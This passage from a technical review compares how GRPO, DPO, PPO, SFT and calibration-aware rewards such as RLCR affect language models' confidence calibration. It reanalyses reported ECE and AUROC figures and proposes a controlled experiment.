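According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning. Its mean confidence on the label tasks was 98.5%, so it could rise by only 1.5 points, and GRPO and DPO each raised it by more than half of that. The GRPO and DPO curves for these tasks look alike, but both also look like the starting model's curve, so they would have looked nearly the same if training had had no effect.

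The SFT result shows that log loss can repair calibration in this model. Xie and colleagues never measured the model's calibration before its first round of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that reward training caused the miscalibration.

The conditions also favored SFT. It applied log loss to the same labels and Yes/No tokens whose probabilities Xie and colleagues later measured, and the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions. Theory predicts good calibration under these conditions.

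In one comparison, confidence measured over a full response was a better guide to correctness after GRPO than after SFT. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one with GRPO and one with SFT on another model's correct solutions. They scored each response by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were on average, then took a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of responses. Compared with a vote among all responses, the restricted vote raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

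Before any reasoning, the order was reversed. AUROC for predicting which problems the model would solve was 0.526 for SFT and 0.320 for GRPO, so the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. But this early confidence depends only on how predictable the first token of the response is, which may have little to do with difficulty. Li and colleagues did not report ECE, so their results show how well confidence separates solved problems from failed ones, but not whether the models were overconfident.

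### TriviaQA: certainty in both directions

TriviaQA without documents is the most informative task in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, because accuracy barely changed and the starting model's confidence was not always near 100%. The next table splits ECE into the part from groups where confidence exceeds accuracy and the part from groups where it is below accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfident part | Underconfident part | ECE |
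|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2% | 72.1% | 0.217 | 0.038 | 0.255 |
| GRPO | 54.4% | 49.7% | 0.072 | 0.119 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 53.3% | 52.9% | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.172 |
| SFT | 52.5% | 54.2% | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Higher accuracy cannot explain the fall in ECE here. The two reward methods made the model's judgments of its answers more extreme, but did not make it more confident in those answers overall. The GRPO model is overconfident in its "No" judgments. In the four least confident groups, it gives "Yes" a probability that rounds to 0.000, although between 14% and 30% of those answers are right.

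The starting model's confidence jumped from low to nearly 1 at an accuracy of around 30%. After training with either GRPO or DPO, the jump came at around 50%. Xie and colleagues note this shift but do not explain it.

Reward maximization predicts that both GRPO and DPO should make a model nearly certain when it judges whether an answer is right, on either side of a 50% chance. If a correct "Yes" or "No" earns 1, "Yes" is the better choice whenever p, the chance that the answer is right, is above 50%. Under GRPO, the penalized objective adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds of "Yes". At β = 0.001, that is −200 when p is 40% and +200 when p is 60%. With pairs that always prefer the correct judgment, DPO adds ln(p/(1 − p))/β, which at β = 0.05 is about −8 when p is 40% and +8 when p is 60%.

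This is the best evidence in the experiment for a shared cause. Two algorithms, one trained with a 0/1 reward and the other with pairs, moved the same model's confidence towards the same step, without any influence from raters' tastes. However, the evidence comes from one run of each method on one small model. The penalties were also so weak that both predicted curves are almost vertical, so the experiment can't show finer differences between the two kinds of reward. The step would appear under any objective that counts only correct decisions, whichever direction of KL the penalty used.

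Such a step makes the confidence less useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the models do so whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to 31% for the starting model, and from 2% to 84% for the SFT model.

### Confidence during a GRPO run

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its long-reasoning mode switched off. In the GRPO run without a penalty, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

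They define this confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response, but that seems inconsistent with the figures. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would need an average token probability of about 0.9999. They probably averaged over tokens instead, in which case the figure measures how predictable the text is. It could rise because the model's style became more uniform, and it need not match the chance of a right answer even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

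Ma and colleagues report that the overconfident part of the calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024. In their full results, those numbers are averages over five mathematics tests, and the figures for AIME 2024 are higher.

| Test and kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfident part | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, token probabilities | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
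| Five tests, token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Five tests, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The paper defines the overconfident part as one component of ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE, yet after GRPO the reported values are 0.505 for the overconfident part and 0.370 for ECE. A mean confidence of 0.98 with 42.5% accuracy would also imply an ECE of at least 0.555. Either the confidence curve comes from other questions, or the paper computes some of these quantities differently from how it describes them. The steady rise in confidence is believable, but the reported size of the calibration loss is unreliable.

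AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points of accuracy, and the 15-point gain amounts to four or five problems. Ma and colleagues sampled several responses to each problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

The GRPO run in the last row of the table did not elicit stated confidence during training. Assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%. Accuracy rose by more, so ECE fell, as on the label tasks above, but AUROC fell almost to chance. Training on correctness alone can therefore affect stated confidence through the shared weights, though here it did more to make the figures uninformative than to inflate them.

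### The comparison nobody has run

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same starting model with both a learned preference reward and an outcome reward and then measured calibration. None appears to have matched the two kinds of training by KL distance or accuracy, either.

Some experiments come close to comparing how preference-based and outcome-based training affect calibration. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO and with DPO, but measured accuracy and the faithfulness of the written reasoning, not calibration. *LoVeC* (2025) compared GRPO and DPO on stated confidence, but both methods rewarded confidence that agreed with the facts, so neither used an ordinary reward.

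In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and a bonus for confident wording, roughly what a bad rater might favor. The ECE of its answer probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the untrained model and 0.099 for a copy trained with ordinary SFT. These differences were well within chance. Rewarding a confident tone may not affect answer probabilities, which would fit an account in which calibration loss has separate causes. But the model resisted the planted answers before training, the run was short, and Sahoo did not measure stated confidence.

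A test should start with a calibrated model, so that any loss of calibration can be measured. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, shows that this is practical. Supervised training gave Qwen3-0.6B-Base an ECE of about 0.014 on familiar kinds of question, with single-letter answers and no reasoning. Yuan then continued training with several rewards and losses, and included a copy that had only more log-loss training. The test also needs this control to separate the effect of the reward from harm that any further training would do.

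From this starting point, three copies would learn with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on the same questions:

- one with a verifier's 0/1 reward
- one with a reward model fitted to comparisons that the right answer always wins
- one with a reward model fitted to human comparisons of the same responses

Any difference between the copies trained with the verifier and on accurate comparisons would come from the form of the reward, while any difference between the copies trained on accurate and human comparisons would come from the raters. A fourth copy could be trained with DPO, though it would also differ in learning from a fixed set of responses. The training algorithm should not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards as GRPO does, since *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfidence to that step alone.

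Some of the questions should have answers that can't be learned, so that accuracy doesn't hide changes in confidence. For example, the experimenter could invent categories of question in which answer A is correct at random 55%, 70% or 90% of the time. The best possible accuracy is then fixed, and the experimenter knows the true probability. On ordinary questions, the experimenter can at least compare models only on questions that both attempted, as Tu and colleagues did.

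Giving every copy the same β would not match them. For confidence on the 70% questions to reach 90%, a KL distance of 0.12, the log-odds formulas give a β of about 0.30 with a verifier and 0.63 with accurate comparisons. A single group of questions is not enough either, because with two possible answers the distance already determines the confidence. The other groups provide the test:

| Chance that A is right | Predicted confidence, verifier (β = 0.30) | Predicted confidence, accurate comparisons (β = 0.63) |
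|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| 60% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| 70% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

If maximizing reward is the shared cause, the two curves should almost coincide. A gap of several points would mean something else contributes, such as the optimizer or an imperfect reward model. Temperature scaling could reveal the small remaining difference. A temperature of 2.59 restores every value in the last column exactly, but leaves the verifier-trained model at 87% on the 90% questions.

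Detecting differences of this size takes many questions. With 1,000 questions in the 70% group, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 1.4 points. With 30 questions, the size of AIME 2024, it is more than 8 points. Researchers would also need to repeat each copy's training run several times and measure sample agreement, stated confidence and answer probability.

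## Experiments that change the reward

Experiments can also separate the causes by correcting a suspected fault in the reward and then maximizing the corrected reward. If overconfidence disappears, reward maximization alone cannot have produced it. In preference-based training, the suspected fault is that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, while in training with verifiers it is that the reward doesn't depend on confidence. Correcting these faults has reduced overconfidence enough to make a serious case that each kind of training has its own cause, at least for the confidence that models state in words.

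### A reward model that favors high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models score confident responses higher, whatever their quality. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, drawing high figures at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. When two copies of a response differed only in this figure, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher figure above the other, even if the response was bad. When the better response had the low figure and the worse response had the high one, the models scored the worse response higher far more often than they did without figures.

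Raters probably did not teach this bias directly. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely includes prompts that ask for a confidence figure or responses that give one. The reward models may have learned from other text that raters tend to prefer assured responses, and then applied the same preference to confidence figures.

Reward maximization can amplify a mild bias of this kind until the model almost always states the confidence level that the reward favors. Suppose that after some answer the reference model writes "90% sure" 60% of the time and "60% sure" 40% of the time, and that the reward model scores the first version 0.5 higher. Maximizing this reward at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of "90% sure" by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability from 60% to 99.6%.

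Leng and colleagues tested two corrections in RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In PPO-M, they first fine-tune the reward model on responses with appended figures. It learns to score a better response higher with a high figure than with a low one, and a worse response higher with a low figure. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the figure from the response, scores what remains, and adds

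2 × (score − running average of scores) × (confidence − 0.5)

If a response scores 0.6 above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.48 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.48. If it scores 0.6 below average, the signs reverse. Neither method requires correctness labels.

The next table shows their results for Llama3-8B, averaged over six tests in which the model answered without reasoning first. The third row is a control in which some training prompts included a request for a confidence figure but the reward model was unchanged.

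| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO, with confidence requested | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

The control is the best evidence that the reward model's bias matters. Average stated confidence rose only from about 94% before PPO to 95% after ordinary PPO, in which the reward model had no confidence figures to score. In the control, the reward model could score those figures, and the average reached about 99.7%, with almost every answer given at full confidence and AUROC nearly at chance. These averages assume that the models were overconfident at every confidence level. PPO-M used the same prompts as the control with a corrected reward model, and the resulting model was better calibrated than the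 model before PPO.

Both corrections kept most of the benefit of RLHF. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, the scores were 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Mistral-7B, the average ECE on the same six tests was 0.401 after ordinary PPO and 0.327 after PPO-M.

Ordinary PPO harmed calibration less than Leng and colleagues suggest. On Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons with the supervised model, mostly because accuracy rose. On Mistral-7B without reasoning, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but never by more than 0.017. Leng and colleagues' headline result on GSM8K, a 0.064 fall in ECE and a 2.7-point gain in accuracy, appears to be PPO-M's improvement over the control, not over ordinary PPO.

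An ECE of 0.33 or more is still very bad, and the form of the corrections may be partly responsible. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance that its response scores 0.6 above average and a 30% chance that it scores 0.6 below. The expected adjustment is then 0.48 × (confidence − 0.5), which is highest when the model states 100% confidence, even though 70% would be accurate. PPO-M's training pairs teach the reward model only when to prefer high confidence and when to prefer low confidence. Neither correction is a proper scoring rule, so both still give the model a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

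### Why a verifier makes guessing free

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and c the confidence the model states. Under a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else does not depend on the model's stated confidence. Under this reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

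*Beyond Binary Rewards* corrects this with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence figure. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score of the figure. Its expected value is

p − p × (1 − c)² − (1 − p) × c²

The expected reward has slope 2(p − c) with respect to c, so it is highest at c = p, where it equals p².

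| Chance of being right | 0/1 reward, any stated confidence | RLCR, stating the true chance | RLCR, stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.90 |

RLCR penalizes a model for overstating its confidence but doesn't discourage guessing. An unlikely guess with accurately stated confidence still earns slightly more on average than the 0 a model gets for declining to answer and reporting zero confidence.

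Because p² rises with p, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. This does not hold for every proper scoring rule. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Honest answers earn less than deliberately wrong ones unless their chance of being right exceeds about 65%. In a toy task of predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution, a model trained with the log version gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. It had an ECE of 0 but 0% accuracy, while the Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions the log version did not collapse, but its results were slightly worse.

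The next table compares each model before training, after RLVR with the 0/1 reward, and after RLCR. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from several supplied passages.

| Model and training data | Accuracy (%) | ECE, same task | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | 16.4 → 61.7 / 61.3 | 0.79 → 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.48 / 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 / 62.1 | 0.53 → 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.46 / 0.21 |
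| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.1 → 72.9 / 72.7 | 0.39 → 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.49 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.1 → 62.7 / 61.8 | 0.34 → 0.36 / 0.23 | 0.28 → 0.29 / 0.17 |

Each cell gives the value before training, after RLVR, and after RLCR. RLCR had a lower ECE than RLVR in all eight comparisons, and its accuracy on the training task was at most 0.9 points lower. The main runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective limited reward maximization. If maximizing expected reward necessarily inflated stated confidence, these runs should have shown it.

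The table is weaker evidence that RLVR caused the overconfidence. With OLMo-2, RLVR halved ECE on HotpotQA and left it unchanged elsewhere. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 45 points, while average stated confidence rose only from about 95% to almost 100%, assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level. ECE clearly worsened only for Qwen2.5-7B on tasks it had not trained on, where accuracy hardly changed. Part of that increase in ECE could come from how the experimenters asked for confidence. The untrained model wrote the figure as part of its response, while the RLVR model had to complete a sentence appended to its response.

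The information needed to judge an answer was still available after RLVR. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. A separate classifier that read the RLVR model's responses reached an ECE of 0.07. Asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis, so most of its improvement over RLVR came from the reward.

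Cruder rewards also gave better calibration than RLVR. A reward of 0.5 for answering "I don't know" lowered ECE to 0.31. With this reward, a model learns only whether its chance of being right is above 50%. Training on the Brier score without a reward for correctness led the model to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### Calibrated figures after concentrated answers

RLCR repairs stated confidence, but its theory implies that answers should remain concentrated. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that the best response gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability of being correct. In the 70/30 example, a model that states its confidence honestly earns an average of 0.49 for A and 0.09 for B. The difference is 0.40, the same as under the 0/1 reward. At β = 0.1, the target distribution therefore still gives A 99.2% of the time, and agreement between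 samples remains as inflated as before, even when the model correctly says it is 70% sure.

When stating the correct probability earns the most reward, a model can concentrate its outputs on that statement. Training that calibrates stated confidence therefore cannot refute mode-seeking as the reason sample agreement loses its calibration.

There is some direct evidence that training can improve the calibration of stated confidence without making sampled answers more varied. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLVR and with RLCR, then sampled three answers to each question and counted the distinct ones. On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases to diagnose, RLCR lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.34 to 0.02, but the share of distinct answers was 50% after RLCR, compared with 62% after RLVR. On HotpotQA with some passages removed,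 ECE was 0.13 after RLCR and 0.48 after RLVR, while the shares of distinct answers were similar, at 62% and 59%. Puri and colleagues did not test whether sample agreement was calibrated. Some DDXPlus cases have several acceptable diagnoses, so repetition there does not necessarily indicate overconfidence.

Their own method has the model give several answers in one response. Given a patient with fever who is coughing up blood, the model might write tuberculosis with confidence 0.40, pneumonia with 0.30 and bronchitis with 0.30. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list. If the model also has to state its confidence, the average Brier score of its confidence figures is subtracted from that number. A separate format reward makes the answers differ.

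| DDXPlus, three answers per case | Share of answers correct | Accuracy of one answer | ECE of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, one answer per response | 62% | 50% | 0.34 |
| RLVR, three answers per response | 79% | 42% | 0.16 |
| RLCR, one answer per response | 65% | 55% | 0.02 |
| RLCR, three answers per response | 77% | 43% | 0.01 |

The lists cover more correct diagnoses, but the accuracy of a single answer falls by 8 to 12 points. On HotpotQA, calibration was also worse, with an ECE for the first answer of 0.31 with lists, compared with 0.13 with single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidence figures sum to 1, although the correct answer was in the list less than 30% of the time.

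When a model lists several answers, each response contains variety, even if the model writes the same list every time. The objective treats a whole list as one response, so expected reward favors the best list just as it favors the best single answer. When Puri and colleagues drew ten lists of three for each medical case, the 30 entries contained only about eight different diagnoses, though that was still twice as many as in 30 separate answers from the RLVR model. The method corrects stated confidence on some tasks and makes the alternatives visible, but the results do not show that repeated samples would reflect the model's uncertainty.

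### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that the gradient conflict they describe forces a combined reward such as RLCR's to trade accuracy for calibration. Their own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence figure separately. Averaged over five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139, so DCPO's advantage was mainly in accuracy. When they removed the separation but kept their rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

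Other experiments do not show the same trade-off. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy in each of the four training runs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later compared methods on Qwen3-8B and reported accuracies of 65.3% for RLCR, 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for RLVR. The gradient conflict concerns the direction of a single update, so it doesn't prevent a model from eventually becoming both accurate and calibrated. The response that earns the most under RLCR's reward is also both accurate and calibrated.

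DCPO's reward for confidence is also not a proper scoring rule, although the method's supporting theorem assumes one. The reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the correctness of the response with the share of responses in its group that are right. If the two have equal weight and 70% of the group is right, the target is 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell whether its response is right then maximizes its reward by overstating its confidence. Always stating 0.85 earns −0.15 on average, while stating the true 0.70 earns −0.21. This matters less when the model can recognize its mistakes, and the measured ECE suggests that it often can.

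### When the model rarely states low confidence

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence levels that the model sometimes states. Wang and colleagues found that three released reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and mostly used a few high values. During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

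They explain this with the same property of policy gradients that lets more likely answers gain probability faster than others. The gradient for each figure is its probability times its advantage, which here is its expected score minus the average.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can state either 95% or 30%. With a Brier reward, the expected score is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%. The gradient in favor of "30%" is 0.106 if the model writes it half the time, but only 0.008, about 13 times smaller, if the model writes it 2% of the time. At that 2% rate, a group of eight responses would contain at least one "30%" only 15% of the time.

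CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response is given a target confidence halfway between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 responses that are right. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.30, so the average over all 50 is 0.60. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, the training set is balanced to contain equal numbers of responses for each target. The model learns the confidence targets from all responses but learns the reasoning only from correct ones.

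| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.851 | 0.104 | 0.173 |

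The accuracy and AUROC figures are for mathematics. CalibSFT improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested. Used alone, with no reward, CalibSFT reached about the same ECE on mathematics as RLCR.

These results suggest that a faulty reward is not the whole problem. RLCR's reward is correct, but training with it still left the model's confidence figures in too narrow a range, because policy gradients are slow to move probability away from an existing peak. The range was already narrow before this training, so the experiment does not show what caused it. Wang and colleagues also report that CalibSFT improved the calibration of token probabilities and of voting among samples. This suggests that repairing the calibration of one kind of confidence can also improve another, but CalibSFT changes the starting model, not the reward.

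### When the reward scores the sampling probability

A proper scoring rule could in principle repair the calibration of answer probabilities in the same way, by scoring the probability the model assigned to its answer. Yuan shows that this fails when the score is used as an ordinary policy-gradient reward.

Suppose a model gives the three options in a question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first option is correct. The Brier reward for a sampled option is 1 − (outcome − probability)².

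| Option | Probability | Brier reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.036 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.91 | +0.034 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.99 | +0.114 |

The least likely wrong option gets the highest reward, because a probability of 0.1 is a good forecast for an option that is wrong. But a policy gradient makes high-reward options more likely, so training raises the probability of the wrong options and lowers that of the correct one. With only two options, the rewards are always equal (in the 70/30 example, both earn 0.91 when A is correct), so the model learns nothing.

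The update goes wrong because changing the model changes both how often it picks each option and what score each option receives, and an ordinary policy gradient counts only the first effect. In one run on a small decision model built from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, this update reduced accuracy on rating questions from a sentiment test from 63.6% to 11.1%. Using the Brier score as a loss and differentiating through the probability kept accuracy at 62.2%, and using correctness minus probability as the reward kept it at 62.4%.

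RLCR avoids this failure because its score depends on the confidence the model states, not on how likely the model is to state it. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, "70% sure" earns the same average reward whether the model writes it in every sample or in one of a hundred.

Correctly scoring answer probability did not beat simpler methods when the correct labels were available. Yuan compared four rewards and losses based on sampled answers with supervised training followed by a single temperature correction. None of the four rewards and losses had a lower average ECE than the supervised method on four kinds of label that the model had not seen in training, even with their own temperature corrections.

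### Rewarding agreement among samples

The mode-seeking account makes its clearest prediction about confidence measured by sample agreement, which only one of these methods targets directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 0/1 reward and adds a bonus based on how often the other responses in the group agree with the one being scored. The bonus increases with agreement if the response is right and decreases with agreement if it is wrong.

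If five of eight responses are right and give the same answer, each of the five agrees with four of the other seven and gets a bonus of 4/7, or 0.57. If the three wrong responses all give the same answer, each agrees with two of the other seven and gets 5/7, or 0.71. If they give three different answers, each gets 1. The weight of the bonus rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA questions without the passages and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. They drew 16 responses to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and computed confidence from the entropy of the groups. This confidence is generally lower than the share of the most common answer. For example, if seven samples answer Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, it is 0.45 instead of 0.70. The resulting ECE is therefore not comparable with the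 figures from Nakkiran and colleagues.

| Model | ECE before training | After RLVR | After RLVR with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Ordinary RLVR barely changed average ECE, which is evidence against any strong version of the shared-cause account, in which outcome-based training quickly ruins sample agreement. The effect is a little clearer on the three question sets not used in training, where accuracy stayed almost constant. Llama's average ECE on these sets rose from 0.132 to 0.162 and Mistral's from 0.182 to 0.190, while Qwen's did not change. The runs were short, using 10,000 questions, and the starting models had already been instruction-trained, which may have caused some of the calibration loss.

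The bonus lowered ECE substantially in all three models and raised average AUROC. ECE was also lower than RLVR's under four other ways of computing confidence from the samples. However, the bonus reduced accuracy somewhat on HotpotQA, where Llama reached 27.0% with it and 30.8% without it. When Llama was trained on the bonus alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%. Yu and colleagues also report a lower average ECE than RLCR's, but they scored RLCR on its stated confidence, so that comparison mixes stated confidence with confidence computed from samples.

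A short calculation shows which questions the bonus can repair. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and π the probability with which the model currently gives it. In a large group, with a bonus weight of 1, the expected reward for giving the answer is

p + p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π) = 1 − π × (1 − 2p)

If p is below 50%, the reward falls as the model gives the answer more often, so training spreads probability across the answers. With ten equally likely answers, the model settles at 10% for each, and agreement matches accuracy. If p is above 50%, the reward rises as the model gives the answer more often. In the 70/30 example, A earns 0.40 more than B whatever the model's current probabilities, the same gap as with the verifier alone, so the model still learns to give A every time and is right 70% of the time.

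The bonus should therefore help most on questions the model has no good answer to. In all three models, ECE fell further on HotpotQA, where at most 31% of responses were right after RLVR, than on TriviaQA, where at least half were. For Llama, ECE fell relative to RLVR by 0.159 on HotpotQA and 0.023 on TriviaQA. But the models were trained on HotpotQA, which could also explain the larger gain there.

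The success of this bonus does not favor two separate causes over one shared cause. Expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities only if the reward for each response is fixed. The bonus makes the reward for an answer depend on how often the model gives it, which removes the linearity that causes calibration loss on the shared-cause account. RLCR keeps that linearity and corrects only the confidence the model states.

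## Experiments that change the penalty or the optimizer

Other experiments keep the reward the same and change either the penalty that restrains the model or the rule that turns rewards into updates. If the form of the objective causes overconfidence, such a change should affect calibration even when the data and task stay the same. Few of these experiments measured calibration. Most measured how varied the model's responses were, which is a poor substitute.

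### Other divergences in preference-based training

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Beyond Reverse KL* by giving DPO different penalties. DPO expresses a response's reward through the ratio u = π/π_ref. With the usual reverse-KL penalty the reward is β × log(u), and with a forward-KL penalty it is −β/u, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. Wang and colleagues derived the formula for a family of divergences, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two KLs. They then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human comparisons of assistant responses.

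To measure calibration, they treated each pair of responses as a two-way question. The model's confidence was the probability it gave the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They plotted ECE during training for each divergence at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. ECE rose as training continued, but less so with a larger β. They did not conclude which divergence gave the best calibration.

DPO harms calibration even though its loss is a log loss, because that loss calibrates the predicted preference, σ(β × log(u_preferred / u_rejected)), rather than the probabilities with which the model writes the two responses. To predict a 70% preference at β = 0.1, the logarithm must reach 8.5, so the model has to multiply its odds of writing the preferred response rather than the rejected one by about 4,800.

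The effect of β doesn't show which possible cause is responsible, because a larger β also limits the damage from a faulty reward. Comparing divergences at the same β would not be fair either, because accuracy on the preference data was 67.2% with reverse KL but 54.3% with forward KL, which is close to guessing. If the forward-KL model had a lower ECE, that could be because it learned less from the comparisons. The test also measures calibration against raters' choices, which may not match the truth.

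### A bound on calibration loss

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound. If D is the KL between two models' answers to a question, then

difference in ECE ≤ average over questions of 2 × √(2D)

A model that stays close enough to a calibrated reference should therefore remain nearly calibrated, whatever reward it is trained on, but the KL must be very small for the bound to guarantee this. In the 70/30 example, the indistinguishable questions can be treated as a single prompt whose answer is A with a probability of 70%. Raising the confidence in A from 70% to 90% requires a KL of 0.116 and increases the calibration error by 0.20, while the bound allows an increase of 0.96. Above a KL of 0.125, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the increase. To guarantee an increase of at most 0.05, the KL must stay below about 0.0003, which in this example lets confidence rise only to 71.1%. The KL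 between whole responses also counts changes in wording, so it is at least as large as the KL between answers and gives an even weaker guarantee.

The proof also has a gap. It compares the model's probabilities with the truth on each question separately, but ordinary ECE pools questions with similar confidence, so the bound can fail. Suppose a model gives A 60% on every question and A is right on 60% of them, so its ECE is zero. Its confidence then moves to 60.1% on the questions where A is right and 59.9% on the rest. The usual ten confidence groups split at 60%, so A is now always right in one group and always wrong in the other. ECE jumps to 0.48, although the bound allows only about 0.004. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small KL does not guarantee a small change in measured ECE.

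### Changing the weight of entropy

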